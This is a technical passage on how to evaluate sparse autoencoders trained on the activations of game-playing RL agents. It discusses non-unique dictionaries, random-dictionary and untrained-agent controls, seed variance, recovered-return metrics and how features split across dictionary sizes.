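Two SAEs can both reconstruct activations perfectly at low L0 and still have different atoms. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that vary along one direction $v$, as in the code-by-size account of the Heist agent. One SAE can use two atoms at 60° to $v$, tilted to opposite sides. Activating both equally cancels their components perpendicular to $v$ and leaves a vector along $v$. A second SAE can tilt its atoms at right angles to the first pair's tilt and also reconstruct perfectly, although no atom of the first has a cosine above 0.25 with any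 atom of the second. TopK with $k \ge 2$ permits both solutions. An L1 penalty would favour a single atom along $v$, which incurs half the penalty of either pair.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested recovery on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. This result is a reason for caution about pooling the budget of active latents over a feature map, although the test suits a fixed $k$ unusually well because nearly the same number of features are active in every sample.

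High explained variance, like that of the Heist SAEs, should therefore count as evidence only alongside some other figures:

- L0 per position and per map, next to the number of channels
- the number of live latents, and how many of their atoms lie close to a channel axis
- the variance explained by keeping the same number of raw channels at each position

### Controls

Each control below offers a duller explanation for a good score.

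| Control | Worrying result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw channels | They match the labels as well as latents do | The features already had their own channels |
| Random dictionary | It scores nearly as well | Many atoms in few dimensions suffice |
| SAE on an untrained agent | The same latents appear | They reflect the image or the architecture |
| Several seeds | Seeds differ as much as designs | The ranking is chance |
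| Levels held out from training | The score drops | The SAE memorised boards |
| Edge and interior scored apart | One region is much worse | The atoms don't fit that region |

The first control has already changed how one result should be interpreted. In the Sokoban agent studied by Taufeeque and colleagues, single channels outperformed the latents on six of seven features.

SAEs whose dictionaries stay close to random can score nearly as well as normal SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models while keeping parts of the SAEs at or near random values. In their most successful baseline, every atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This baseline explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the normal SAE, and had similar scores on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on using latents to edit specific facts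 (0.73 against 0.72). However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves an atom considerable room to learn. With completely frozen atoms, explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6, so learning the directions did matter.

This control is even more important for a 32-channel agent. The closest of 512 random atoms has a cosine of about 0.5 with any given vector, so subtracting that atom's contribution removes about a quarter of the vector's squared length. Costa and colleagues built an SAE whose encoder repeats this step, subtracting one atom's contribution before choosing the next. After eight rounds, about $0.75^8 = 10\%$ of the squared length would remain, so a random dictionary could explain around 90% of the variance of structureless activations at $k = 8$. This is a rough estimate and a one-pass encoder would do worse, but Taufeeque and colleagues set 90% as the threshold for their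 SAEs.

Costa and colleagues also found that the sparsity rule changes what an SAE learns. On handwritten digits, their ReLU SAE learned atoms that resembled whole digits, while the TopK versions learned pen strokes. If one design uses an L1 penalty and the other TopK, a difference between their atoms may come from the sparsity rule rather than from spatial extent.

Evidence from language models is discouraging for the use of an untrained agent as a control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs often got similar reconstruction and interpretability scores on trained and random networks. But the trained network's latents responded to increasingly varied words in later layers, while those of random networks still responded to only one or a few. In *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE tests,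 SAEs on trained networks also scored only slightly better on automated interpretability, but much better on most scores that use labels.

This control may work better for games, since Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Even so, an SAE trained on a random Sokoban agent could still find a "target" latent, because each kind of tile has its own colour and random filters probably preserve enough of that information. It should not find a latent for the agent's next move. The random agent's weights should match the mean and variance of the trained weights in each layer, because in Heap and colleagues' tests, networks randomised this way resembled the trained network more than its original initialisation did.

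A difference between two designs can come from the random seed alone. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar SAEs with three seeds each, and on several standard scores a different SAE scored best with each seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a score over five repeats, two single runs have to differ by about $3.9s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Training five SAEs of each design and comparing the averages lowers the required difference to about $1.5s$.

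*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends also reporting how many latents reappear across seeds. That number depends on $k$: in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$. The unstable latents may matter little, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 SAEs and found that removing them barely affected reconstruction, even when four times as many were removed as in the comparison with stable latents. Agreement across seeds can also be uninformative, because SAEs that all copy the channels will agree perfectly.

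Scoring edge and interior separately also requires choosing which mean to use in the explained-variance formula. With one common mean, reproducing a constant frame left by padding raises an SAE's score. Suppose the total variance is 100, differences between the positions' averages account for 40, and the SAE's error is 10. Explained variance is 90% around one common mean but 83% around a separate mean for each position. Per-location dictionaries store the separate means in their biases, so the second figure is fairer for comparing them with a shared dictionary.

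### Recovered return

Recovered return tests whether a reconstruction preserves what the agent needs, which explained variance can't do. But the agent may not need much. Fel and colleagues gradually degraded the activations of an image model and found that classification hardly suffered until the remaining explained variance fell to about 80%. Estimating depth required about 90%. An agent can tolerate even more degradation, because it sees the board again after each move and can correct a mistake. In Heist, a detour may not reduce the reward. The Sokoban agent also has a memory $c$ beside its hidden state $h$, so replacing only $h$ leaves the record of the plan in $c$ intact.

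A better measure includes the return when the layer's activations are replaced by their averages:

$$\frac{R_{\text{SAE}} - R_{\text{mean}}}{R_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{mean}}}.$$

If an agent earns 10 points normally, 9.8 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's activations, and 9.5 with their averages instead, its recovered return is 98%. But the SAE has restored only 60% of what the layer contributes, or 0.3 of the 0.5 points. When using averages barely changes the score, the layer is a poor place for this test. Comparing action probabilities on the same observations would also catch changes that don't affect the score.

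None of this tests individual latents. The rest of the agent receives only the sum of the atoms, so two SAEs with the same reconstructions recover the same return, even if they divide up the activations differently. For example, a signed copy recovers 100% of the return because it reconstructs the activations exactly.

A fair comparison should therefore pair recovered return with edits to single latents. A researcher predicts what a latent does, changes it within its normal range, and measures both the predicted effect and any side effects. The baselines are edits of the same size along a random direction and along the best single channel. Korznikov's near-random SAEs did well on a less demanding editing test, in which the choice of latents is learned and many can be changed together. A single latent chosen in advance is less likely to succeed by chance.

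### Different sizes, different units

Even an SAE that passes every test may not have found the only correct set of features. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents with new information reduced the reconstruction error, while the rest increased it until similar latents in the smaller SAE were removed. They also trained SAEs on the atoms of another SAE, and a latent for "Einstein" split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

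The same method would work for comparing the feature-map designs. A pointwise atom is equivalent to a 3 × 3 atom with eight empty cells, so one can add convolutional atoms to a shared dictionary and see whether the error falls. One can also check whether the nine vectors in a 3 × 3 atom are already in the shared dictionary. If they are, the larger atom is a combination of existing atoms, though the agent may still use that combination as a unit.

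Reconstruction quality doesn't determine which units are best. In Erdogan and Lucic's experiments, the SAEs with worse reconstructions often had more useful latents. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A researcher who wants to redirect one push in the Sokoban agent's plan needs a latent for a single square, but a latent for a longer piece of path might be more convenient for describing the whole route, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the map equally well.
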